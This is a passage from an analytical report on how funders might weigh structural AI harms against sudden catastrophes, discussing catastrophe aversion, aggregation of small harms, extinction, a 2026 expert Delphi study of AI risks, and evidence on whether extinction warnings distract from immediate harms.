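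Resilience also depends on somebody surviving and being free to recover, so it offers little protection against extinction. Measures that help a state survive shocks could also help a dictatorship survive them. If AI changes society much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, institutions may not have time to adapt. Governments may not fund resilience either. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* attributes this to slow policymaking in the American federal government and to rules being easier to justify for AI companies than for society at large. Even a funder who prefers resilience must still decide whether to protect the grid, the courts or the food supply first.

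### Policies that do well enough

Another approach is robust satisficing, which means looking for an option that turns out well enough in as many circumstances as possible. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes it as an alternative to maximising expected value when uncertainty is severe. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes a version from the research organisation RAND. Analysts simulate many possible futures, see where each policy fails, and look for policies with low "regret", meaning those that fall little short of the best policy in each future. In a study of climate policy, analysts selected 1,611 plausible combinations of assumptions and found that a carbon tax combined with subsidies for new technology could do better than a tax alone, for example if people differed in their preferences and learned about the technology by using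 it.

Projects A and B show how much depends on the meaning of "well enough". The figures are life-years.

| Risk of disaster without B | Saved by A | Saved by B | Regret from A | Regret from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 200,000 | 48,000 | 0 | 152,000 |
| 1% | 200,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 | 0 |
| 12% | 200,000 | 4.8 million | 4.6 million | 0 |

If "well enough" means saving at least 100,000 life-years, A succeeds in every case and B fails in one. If it means a regret of no more than 160,000, B succeeds in every case and A fails in two. A supporter of either project could pick the definition that favours it.

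Mogensen and Thorstad raise two further problems. Measuring how widely a policy succeeds seems to require weighting the possible futures, and those weights look a lot like the probabilities that analysts say they don't have. It is also unclear why anyone should settle for a good enough result instead of looking for the best policy that is also robust. They suggest both problems may have answers. For the second, they draw on approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. A policy would count as approved in each possible future where it does well enough, and the policy with the most approval would win.

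### Dividing the money

A funder who finds several moral views plausible could also give each a share of the budget. One share might go to helping people harmed now, another to preventing disasters and another to preventing a permanent seizure of power. Each view's priorities would then get some funding even if the funder had misjudged that view's importance. Greaves describes donors who hedge in a related way. They give a significant amount to charity, but less than they might, because they are unsure how much good it does.

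The shares depend on how the funder counts the views. If A, B and C each represent one view, B gets a third of the money. If the funder splits the view favouring B into two, one that counts future generations and one that counts only people now alive, B gets half.

Splitting the budget can also produce a worse result than choosing one project. If half the money achieves half the effect, dividing the budget equally between B and C prevents 5,000 deaths and cuts the chance of a seizure by 0.05 points. Spending it all on D prevents 8,000 deaths and cuts the chance of a seizure by the same amount. Splitting makes more sense when the first dollars spent on each project do the most good.

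## Whether it matters that a harm is concentrated or spread out

The usual expected-value calculation multiplies the number of deaths by their probability, so it ignores whether people die together or separately. If 1,000 people each face an independent 1-in-1,000 risk of death, on average one of them will die. If they instead face a single 1-in-1,000 chance of all dying at once, the average is still one death, and each person's own risk is unchanged.

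| | Independent risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies | 37% | 99.9% |
| Exactly one person dies | 37% | 0% |
| Two or more die | 26% | 0.1% |
| Ten or more die | About 1 in 9 million | 0.1% |

Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define catastrophe aversion as preferring the less spread-out range of death tolls when the average is the same. A catastrophe-averse person would choose the independent risks here, even though somebody would probably die, while a catastrophe-accepting person would choose the shared risk. Standard cost-benefit analysis is neutral because it multiplies expected deaths by a fixed sum per life.

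### Reasons to keep deaths apart or together

The American president and vice president do not travel together, because the country would be much worse off if it lost both at once. But the economist Thomas Schelling described a case in which he thought a family of four should fly together. They must fly, and one of the four available planes has a fatal defect, but nobody knows which. If they take separate planes, exactly one of them will die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a three-in-four chance that they all live and a one-in-four chance that they all die, leaving nobody to mourn.

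In both cases, the reason for the choice is what happens to the survivors, and the same is true of large disasters. Sunstein compared a certain loss of 200 lives with a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million, about two-thirds of the American population when he wrote. He gave priority to the second danger because he thought losing 200 million people would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200. Hospitals, farms and courts might stop working, and many more people could then die.

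A funder can include those later deaths in an ordinary expected-value calculation without appealing to catastrophe aversion. If she also gave large death tolls extra weight because of the disruption, she would count the disruption twice. Catastrophe aversion makes a separate difference only if deaths are worse when they happen together, even after she has counted all the consequences.

### Keeney's conflict with equal risks

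In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that catastrophe aversion conflicts with another attractive idea, that people should share risks equally. Suppose two workers have a dangerous job to do. Either one of them takes a 20% chance of death, or each takes a 10% chance.

| | One takes the whole risk | Each takes half |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies | 80% | 81% |
| One dies | 20% | 18% |
| Both die | 0% | 1% |

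Suppose two people face independent risks of death, p and q, that add up to 0.2. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 however the risk is divided. Sharing it equally makes it more likely that nobody dies, but also more likely that both do, because the chance that both die is p × q, which is largest when p and q are equal. Let u(0), u(1) and u(2) be the values of outcomes with no deaths, one death and two deaths. Sharing is better only if u(0) + u(2) is greater than 2u(1), but catastrophe aversion requires it to be smaller. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved more generally that anyone who values outcomes by the number of deaths and prefers to share risks equally must prefer an uncertain death toll to a certain one with the same expected value.

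The proof assumes that the risks are independent. If the workers drew lots and the loser did the whole job, each would start with a 10% risk and they could never both die, but one might die while the other went home. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, therefore separate fairness in the chances people face from fairness in what eventually happens to them. Drawing lots gives people equal chances, but their outcomes are guaranteed to be equal only if they must all live or all die together.

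Governments could face a similar choice with AI. If every hospital in a country used the same diagnostic system, no region would have a worse one, but a single fault could harm patients everywhere. A fault would harm fewer patients at once if hospitals used different systems, but some patients would always be diagnosed by a weaker system.

### How safety regulators treat large accidents

Regulators of dangerous industries often build catastrophe aversion into their rules. A Dutch decree on hazardous sites, the *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (Staatsblad, 2004), required officials to compare the risk from each site with three reference values. The values follow the formula 10⁻³/N² a year, where N is the number of deaths. A neutral rule starting from the same value would fall in proportion to N rather than N².

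| Deaths in one accident | Dutch reference value (chance per year) | Neutral rule (chance per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |

Under the Dutch formula, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely. Suppose one plant has a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of an explosion that kills ten people, and another has a 1-in-100-million chance of a gas leak that kills 1,000. The first plant just meets its reference value, while the second exceeds its reference value tenfold, even though its expected deaths are a tenth of the first plant's.

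Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues, in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands*, explain that Dutch regulators developed the formula for liquefied petroleum gas filling stations and later applied it to large chemical plants. The reason they give is that an accident with many victims can shock a nation, while many small accidents go largely unnoticed. This difference in public attention could equally be a reason to worry more about the small accidents. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency (2009) found that practice in several European countries had converged on the same hundredfold drop.

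The Dutch values guided municipalities but left them some freedom, rather than setting a strict limit, according to *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a guide for local officials from the Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving. The strict limit was on the risk to each individual. No home could stand where the yearly risk of death was above one in a million. The guide says the government decided to stop requiring the graph of death tolls and probabilities because officials and citizens found it hard to relate to. The government replaced it with maps of where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. Officials must still consider the chance that ten or more people die, according to *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), a factsheet from the Landelijk Expertisecentrum BrandweerBRZO, a Dutch fire-service centre.

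Catastrophe aversion does not always change priorities. Jonkman and colleagues ranked Dutch flood areas with the catastrophe-averse formula and again with a neutral one, and the same eight areas ranked highest both times, in a somewhat different order. But the expected death tolls in those areas ranged only from about 330 to 1,600. AI risks vary far more in size, so the choice of formula could matter much more for them.

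Nobody could apply the Dutch formula to the largest AI disasters as it stands. It would permit a 1-in-10¹⁷ chance each year of a disaster that killed 10 million people, which is too small a chance for any test to confirm. The formula also covers each site separately, so a thousand sites that just met the value for 100 deaths would together have a 1-in-10,000 chance of such an accident each year. An AI regulator would have to decide whether a model, a company or every office that uses the model should count as a site. California's SB 53 goes further than the Dutch formula in one respect, because its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out scattered deaths altogether.

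### Whether the public shares this aversion

Most surveys suggest that the public does not want regulators to give large accidents extra weight. In a study of 222 people by Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes, 20% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident on the London Underground were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while some 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. Only 23% chose to spend a safety budget on preventing large accidents rather than small ones. People valued safety more highly on the Underground than on the roads, but Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, attribute the difference to control, voluntariness and responsibility, and none of it to the possibility of a large disaster.

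Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies of this kind. Thirteen show catastrophe acceptance, three show aversion and three are mixed. In one of the exceptions, *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982), Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott asked whether it would be better for one unidentified person in a group of 100 to die for certain, or for each of the 100 to face an independent 1% risk of death. Of 118 people, 100 chose the certain death. When Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 chose the shared risk.

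Keller and Sarin also asked people to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Participants could give everyone the same dose, leaving each islander with a 10% risk of death, or give it all to half of them, leaving that half with a 5% risk and the rest with a 15% risk. The expected number of deaths was ten in both cases. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses, and their choices almost perfectly matched their views about which option was fairer. As Keeney's result would predict, equal doses meant a wider range of possible death tolls. Participants probably accepted this because they wanted equal treatment, not because they thought large accidents were less bad.

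Other answers depended on wording. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200, and another has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. 72% of people chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but 78% chose the gamble when the same outcomes were described as deaths. The type of hazard matters too. One study found that people were averse to catastrophe in nuclear accidents, and another found that they were accepting of it in road accidents. Responsibility may explain some of these differences. In *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety*, Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010) found that people would pay more to prevent deaths caused by railway failures than deaths caused by an adult victim's own recklessness.

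These surveys are weak evidence about AI disasters. The choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. People also become less sensitive to each extra death as the number grows, which psychologists call psychophysical numbing. Someone who treats 1,000 deaths as less than ten times as bad as 100 may do so only because the larger number is hard to imagine.

Attitudes to concentrated harm could greatly change a project's estimated value. Suppose the badness of an accident is the number of deaths raised to some power, where a power of 1 is neutral about whether deaths are concentrated and a higher power counts concentrated deaths as worse. Project B, which cuts the chance of an AI disaster killing 10 million people by 0.1 percentage points, is worth 400,000 life-years on the neutral view and about 2 million at a power of 1.1. At 0.84, which Rheinberger estimated from choices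 about road accidents, it is worth only about 30,000, less than a sixth of the value of ending the biased benefits system in Project A. But those choices involved between one and six deaths a year, so the estimate is not a reliable guide to a disaster a million times larger.

### Harm from many small causes

People who worry about structural harms often have the opposite concern, that we overlook damage when each contribution to it is tiny. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives the best-known illustration. In the "bad old days", each of 1,000 torturers had one victim and turned a switch on that victim's machine 1,000 times. No turn made a difference the victim could feel, but together the 1,000 turns caused severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all 1,000 machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no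 torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers and thinks they obviously act wrongly. He concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it does no noticeable harm by itself. Some philosophers reach the same verdict more simply, arguing that since 1,000 turns take a victim from no pain to agony, at least some turns must make a difference, and each torturer risks making one of them.

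Hiring software could work in much the same way. If 1,000 employers each use a system that slightly lowers an applicant's chances, she may spend years without work even if no single employer does her noticeable harm. An audit of any one system might find only a trivial effect. Regulators would have to add up the effects on each applicant across all the employers, which is a reason to monitor whole markets as well as individual products.

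In Parfit's example, the harm comes from many causes, but each victim suffers terribly. The example therefore doesn't settle what to do when each victim loses only a little.

### Many small losses against a few grave ones

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) describes Jones, who is trapped under equipment in a television transmitter room and is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt its broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. On his view, each person can object to a principle only on their own behalf. No viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's, and no one suffers all the viewers' disappointment combined.

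Alastair Norcross argues in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that enough small harms can outweigh a death. One death seems less bad than a huge number of people each suffering an injury slightly less severe than death, and those injuries seem less bad than a far larger number of people each suffering something slightly milder. Repeating this step eventually reduces the harms to headaches. Anyone who denies that enough headaches could be worse than a death must reject one of the steps or deny that "worse than" carries over from one step to the next.

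Norcross adds that we already trade lives for convenience. A much lower speed limit would save lives, but most people think it is acceptable for a government to reject one because it would make journeys longer. Scanlon's defenders can reply that each driver gains from faster travel and accepts a small risk in return, so nobody sacrifices one group for another. That reply would also apply to a chatbot that saved a billion people some time and posed the same tiny risk to each of them, but not to one whose risks fell almost entirely on a small group of mentally ill users.

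Small losses can add up to very large totals. If an AI product wastes one minute a day for a billion people, it wastes about 694,000 years of their time annually, more than the 400,000 life-years that B saves. But wasting a minute is not as bad as losing a minute of life. If it is only a hundredth as bad, the total falls to about 7,000 life-years. So even someone who accepts Norcross's argument needs a careful estimate of how bad each small harm is.

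This disagreement changes the ranking of the invented projects. If the regime lasts 30 years, adding up all the losses puts Project C first, B second and A last. If a funder instead gives priority to whoever would actually lose most, B comes first, because each victim loses 40 years. Each person under the regime in C loses the equivalent of three years, and each claimant in A loses 0.2 years, or 73 days. Scanlon allows that a somewhat smaller harm than death, such as blindness, might count against a death if it befell enough people. A funder could take a similar middle position and add up only serious losses, but she would have to decide whether losing 73 days of healthy life is serious enough to count.

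Averages can also make a structural harm look more evenly spread than it is. A's victims lose 200,000 life-years in total, which could mean that a million people each lose 73 days, or that 5,000 die 40 years early and the rest lose nothing. In the second case, Scanlon's reasoning would give A's victims claims as serious as those of B's victims. Researchers should therefore look for the people a structural harm hurts most before deciding that it consists of small losses.

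### Whether extinction is a special case

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. With a world population of 8 billion, the smaller war kills 7.92 billion people and the larger one kills 80 million more. By the number of deaths alone, the step from peace to the smaller war is 99 times as bad as the step from there to extinction. Parfit judged the second step worse because extinction would also destroy humanity's future. If a lost future life counts as much as a death, and the future would contain 10 billion lives a century, losing less than a century of it is enough to make the second step worse.

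Someone who gives no weight to people who will never exist can still think extinction is especially bad. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagines learning that the Earth will be destroyed 30 days after one's peaceful death. He thinks many people would lose interest in projects such as curing cancer, because much of what we value depends on other people living after us. This gives living people a stake in humanity's survival, though a smaller one than Parfit's argument does.

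In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested how 2,507 people in Britain and the United States make the comparison. Participants considered three outcomes, which were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that killed 80% of people, and one that killed everyone. They then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers counted those who chose the difference between the second and third as finding extinction "uniquely bad". The table gives the results for a British sample.

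| Version of the question | Found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills people | 23% |
| A catastrophe kills zebras | 44% |
| People become infertile, but nobody is killed | 47% |
| People die, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% |
| People die, and survival would lead to a very long and much better future | 77% |

Schubert, Caviola and Faber conclude that most people focus on the immediate deaths and suffering, and don't think much about the future unless prompted. The results for zebras and infertility support this, since both versions make human deaths less prominent. But half of participants still disagreed with Parfit after a reminder about the long term. The 77% were judging a future that the researchers had told them would be excellent, which nobody can guarantee in reality.

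Parfit treats extinction as special because it would end humanity's whole future, a reason that has little to do with catastrophe aversion. In the infertility case, that future is lost even though humanity dies out over a lifetime and no disaster kills anyone. A funder who agrees with Parfit should worry as much about AI causing a slow extinction as a fast one, if the two are equally likely and equally preventable. Unlike this funder, a catastrophe-averse regulator would give extra weight to a disaster that kills 10 million people even if humanity were certain to recover.

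They could also disagree about how to prepare for the worst. Suppose a refuge would keep 10,000 people alive through a disaster that killed everyone else. Someone who counts only deaths would see the refuge as a tiny improvement, while someone who agrees with Parfit would think it could save most of what is at stake, provided the survivors could rebuild.

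## What experts estimate when both kinds are scored on one scale

To compare slow and sudden harms, a funder needs to know how likely each is and how bad it would be. One way to find out is to ask experts the same question about every AI risk, with answers on the same scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) did this with 272 experts from 37 countries.

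### How the study worked

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The 24 risks came from a list that researchers compiled from 74 earlier frameworks.

Each expert judged the severity of only those risks they said they knew about. The number of experts was 84 for weapons and cyberattacks, 80 for power centralization, 100 for discrimination, and 66 for inequality and unemployment.

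For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was by 2030. One expert on discrimination thought biased systems for hiring, credit and health care were spreading without enough safeguards, and gave 70 points to "substantial" harm, 30 to "severe" harm and none to "catastrophic" harm. The experts scored each risk twice, once for "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no new measures aimed at AI, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

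The scale covers ten types of harm, four of which appear below in shortened form.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Discrimination | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Noticeable bias at most | Slight irregularities |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised | Systematic voter suppression |
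| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Apartheid-like conditions | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Systemic oppression worldwide | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

If a risk could cause several types of harm, the experts scored it at the highest level that any of those harms reached, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study.

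### What the experts estimated

The table gives the average chance of catastrophic harm for the four risks with the highest severity scores. "Dangerous capabilities" means that AI systems gain abilities such as deception or weapons design, which could do harm through misuse or by accident. "Competitive dynamics" means that companies or states race to build AI and release unsafe systems.

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigation |
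|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |

Experts put inequality and unemployment at 11% with mitigation, the same as power centralization. They put discrimination lower, between 5% and 10% with mitigation. Only 34 experts rated environmental harm, such as pollution from powering data centres. They put it at 12% with mitigation and, according to the trade publication PPC Land, 17% under business as usual.

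The three-point gap between weapons and power centralization is small compared with the uncertainty. Each interval reflects how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts. Two averages can differ even when their intervals overlap, so it is better to calculate an interval for the gap itself. If the two groups of experts were independent, that 95% interval would run from about −6 to +12 points. The study gives no good reason to rank either risk above the other. It does count against treating power centralization as a minor concern, since even the bottom of its interval is 12%. However, these intervals don't account for the possibility that the experts as a group are wrong.

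A second question showed everyone all 24 risks and asked them to choose up to three that worried them most, which avoided the problem of different people rating different risks. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and power centralization second with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this list but twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find risks outside their own field more striking, or may care about something the severity scale doesn't measure.

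The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, suggests that some risks stay high despite mitigation because of competition, market concentration and the replacement of human labour. The experts' estimates only partly support this. Mitigation cut the estimated chance of catastrophe by similar amounts for weapons (43%) and power centralization (39%). For competitive dynamics, which is as structural as any risk on the list, it cut the chance by more than half.

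The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. The chance could be as low as 21.5%, the estimate for dangerous capabilities alone, if the other catastrophes could happen only together with that one. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts about the combined chance, and they warn against inferring a high one because the risks probably overlap.

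### What counts as catastrophic

A risk could reach the top level without killing anyone, because a loss of $100 billion was enough. News reports made the results sound deadlier than they were. For example, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions".

One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, their $100 billion in lost income would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole were flourishing. At $7 million per life, the lowest value American transport regulators use, 1 million deaths would be as bad as a loss of $7 trillion, which is 70 times the financial threshold of $100 billion.

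Slow, familiar losses could also add up to a catastrophe. In two comments in the study, experts treat $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years, as the threshold and say that cyberattacks or financial scams involving AI already exceed it. Anyone who reads the scale this way will give weapons and cyberattacks a very high chance of catastrophe, even if they don't expect a large attack. Suppose a fifth of the experts gave 100% for this reason and the rest gave 1%. The average would be 20.8%, almost exactly the published 21%, so that figure shouldn't be read as the chance of a sudden disaster.

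The 18% for power centralization also covers far more than seizures of power. The category's full name in the study was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", and its definition included greater inequality. One expert measured it by the share of the American stock market held by the ten largest companies. Another imagined dominant firms driving new laboratories out of business. A third described companies selling personal data to a government that used it for surveillance.

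The scale makes it hard for discrimination to score highly. It puts institutionalised discrimination on the same level as 1 to 99 casualties, and only oppression "at global scale" counts as catastrophic. Australia's Robodebt scheme, with well over a billion dollars of unlawful debts, would count as "severe" for its financial cost. But the effects of such a scheme on one country's minorities could not reach the top level as discrimination, however long it lasted. Part of the gap between discrimination and weapons may come from these definitions rather than from what the experts expect to happen.

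The experts also disagreed about what to compare AI with. One discussed a formula for estimating kidney function that overstates how well some patients' kidneys work, so fewer of them receive transplants and some die waiting. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance wouldn't cover. An expert could count all the deaths linked to the formula, or only those the alternative would have prevented. A funder needs to know how many deaths the alternative would have prevented, but the study did not specify which count to use.

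### If lock-in counted for more

The scale puts "authoritarian lock-in" on the same level as just over 1 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues concede that this may be wrong and that lock-in might, for example, belong closer to 100 million. A small correction like this could reverse the order of the two risks.

Let a catastrophe as bad as 1 million deaths count as one unit of harm. If every catastrophe were that bad, weapons and cyberattacks would have an expected harm of 0.21 units and power centralization 0.18. Now suppose that a share *f* of the power catastrophes are lock-ins, each worth 100 units. The expected harm from power centralization becomes:

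0.18 × (1 + 99*f*)

This exceeds 0.21 when *f* is above about 0.17%, or one in 600. Power centralization would therefore rank higher if the chance of a lock-in by 2030 were above about one in 3,300. With mitigation, the two risks start closer together, and a share of about 0.09% would be enough.

The same correction has to apply to weapons. An engineered pandemic might kill 100 million people, and the scale puts even extinction in the same category as 1 million deaths. The next table shows how the threshold changes if some weapons catastrophes also count as 100 units.

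| Share of weapons catastrophes worth 100 units | Share of power catastrophes that must be lock-ins for the risks to be equal |
|---|---|
| None | 0.17% |
| 1% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 11.8% |

The threshold also rises if the other power catastrophes are less bad than 1 million deaths. If each were a $100 billion loss, equivalent to about 14,000 deaths at $7 million per life, and every weapons catastrophe still killed 1 million people, about 1.2% of power catastrophes would have to be lock-ins.

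The ranking therefore depends mostly on how often each kind of catastrophe is far worse than the minimum, which the experts could not indicate on this scale. It also depends on whether "lock-in" means a world regime that lasts forever, which might well be worse than 100 million deaths, or one that collapses after a generation, which might not be. Anyone who thinks lives and political freedom can't be measured on the same scale would reject the exchange rate altogether.

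### What five years leaves out

The five-year horizon let the experts draw on current trends, but it can understate dangers that grow over time. Suppose one danger has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, while another has a 1% chance in the first year, 2% in the second, and so on. After five years, the steady danger has an 18% chance of having caused a catastrophe and the growing one 14%. After 15 years, the figures are 46% and 72%, so a five-year survey would rank the two in the wrong order for anyone who cares about the longer period.

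There can also be a strong case for starting work now on a harm that scores low by 2030, because the time to act may come well before the harm does. One expert chose loss of human agency as a top concern because people would probably neglect it over the next five years, even though those years might offer the best chance to prevent the worst outcomes.

Saeri and colleagues also note that the experts may have found the thresholds easier to picture for security harms than for gradual social and economic change. A cyberattack that blacks out several countries is a clear event with a date, but people may struggle to say when a slow loss of political influence becomes "global democratic collapse". If vivid harms seem more likely, this would raise the estimates for weapons relative to those for power centralization, but nobody has measured the effect.

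### What the scores can't tell a funder

Experts in the study estimated how bad each risk was, but not how much it would cost to reduce. The description of mitigation they were given was deliberately short, so they may have imagined different policies. They estimated that mitigation would reduce the chance of catastrophe by nine percentage points for weapons and seven for power centralization. If the measures cost $20 billion for weapons and $5 billion for power centralization, each billion would reduce the chance by 0.45 points for weapons and 1.4 for power centralization. Power centralization would then be the better investment despite its slightly lower score. If the costs were reversed, weapons would be the better investment by a wide margin.

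The experts assigned most of the responsibility for acting to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI, and judged users and the wider public most vulnerable.

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, examined public documents from 200 large companies to see which of the same risks they acknowledged. It found no clear relationship between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how many companies mentioned it. Among the 100 largest companies, 41% acknowledged discrimination, 35% acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks, and none acknowledged power centralization; 32% acknowledged no AI risk at all.

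One possible reason is that companies can already be sued under anti-discrimination law, while few would want to describe their own growing power as a danger. But whether a company mentions a risk in public doesn't show whether it is managing that risk. The sample also left out several leading AI developers because they were not publicly traded.

### Who answered

The panel was not a random sample of AI experts. The researchers could trace invitations to 826 experts, of whom 163 took part. Other participants nominated themselves through a public form or came through professional networks. People who worry about AI may be more willing to complete three long questionnaires about its dangers. The experts also rated the risks they had chosen to study, which they may consider unusually serious. About 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America.

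This selection probably raises all the estimates, but it may not raise them equally. The people who rated weapons may have been more alarmed, or more familiar with extreme scenarios, than the people who rated discrimination. Comparing the estimates for two risks therefore also partly means comparing two groups of people. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes, which is the estimate that matters most for comparing catastrophes.

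### Why trained forecasters give lower figures

Earlier forecasting tournaments produced much lower estimates, putting the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, according to Saeri and colleagues. But one of those tournaments defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, 800 times the Delphi threshold, so a large financial loss would not have counted. Someone could give a 20% chance to a loss of $100 billion and a 0.1% chance to 800 million deaths without contradiction.

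Saeri and colleagues say their results are within a factor of ten of estimates from forecasting platforms, and cite a Metaculus question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. This is weak support, because an estimate of 20% is within a factor of ten of a forecast of 2%.

Different definitions do not explain the whole gap. In the 2022 tournament described earlier, AI experts gave far higher chances of extinction from AI than superforecasters did, although both groups answered the same question. AI experts know how the technology works and can describe ways it might fail, while superforecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened. For an unprecedented event, that frequency is zero or unclear, which tends to produce low estimates. People who already think AI is dangerous may also be more likely to become experts on its risks.

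Neither group has a record of predicting AI catastrophes. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress. In the same tournament, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to doubt forecasts that depend on slow progress, but a forecaster who underestimated how fast AI improves could still be right that people will keep it under control.

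In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Weeks of discussion did little to narrow the gap. But when the groups considered the next thousand years and a broader set of harms, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI might do harm and how severe that harm would be.

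A larger survey also found concern about both slow harms and extinction. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control. More than half thought that false information, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality each deserved substantial or extreme concern. Because the survey measured extinction as a probability and the other harms as levels of concern, it can't show which the researchers would put first.

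## Whether work on one kind comes at the expense of the other

Putting one kind of harm first matters only if it makes the other harder to reduce. Warnings about extinction might draw attention away from discrimination, legislators and funders might be able to address only one of the two, or a measure that prevents disasters might make it easier for a few people to seize power.

### Public attention

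In *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, accepts that people should worry about an AI apocalypse. But he told Mills in November 2026 that if the panic is all about AI killing everyone, nobody will be able to talk about anything else. His main example was employment, where he wants governments to encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them.

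The best test of this "distraction hypothesis" is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

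Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating. The third experiment repeated questions from the first two with a larger sample of 4,800 people.

| Rating | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
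| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the two effects in the first row and the +0.18 in the second were statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The one result that supports Mollick, a fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms, narrowly missed significance after the correction. The fall did not reappear in the third experiment, whose result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. A large distraction effect of this kind is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible. People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

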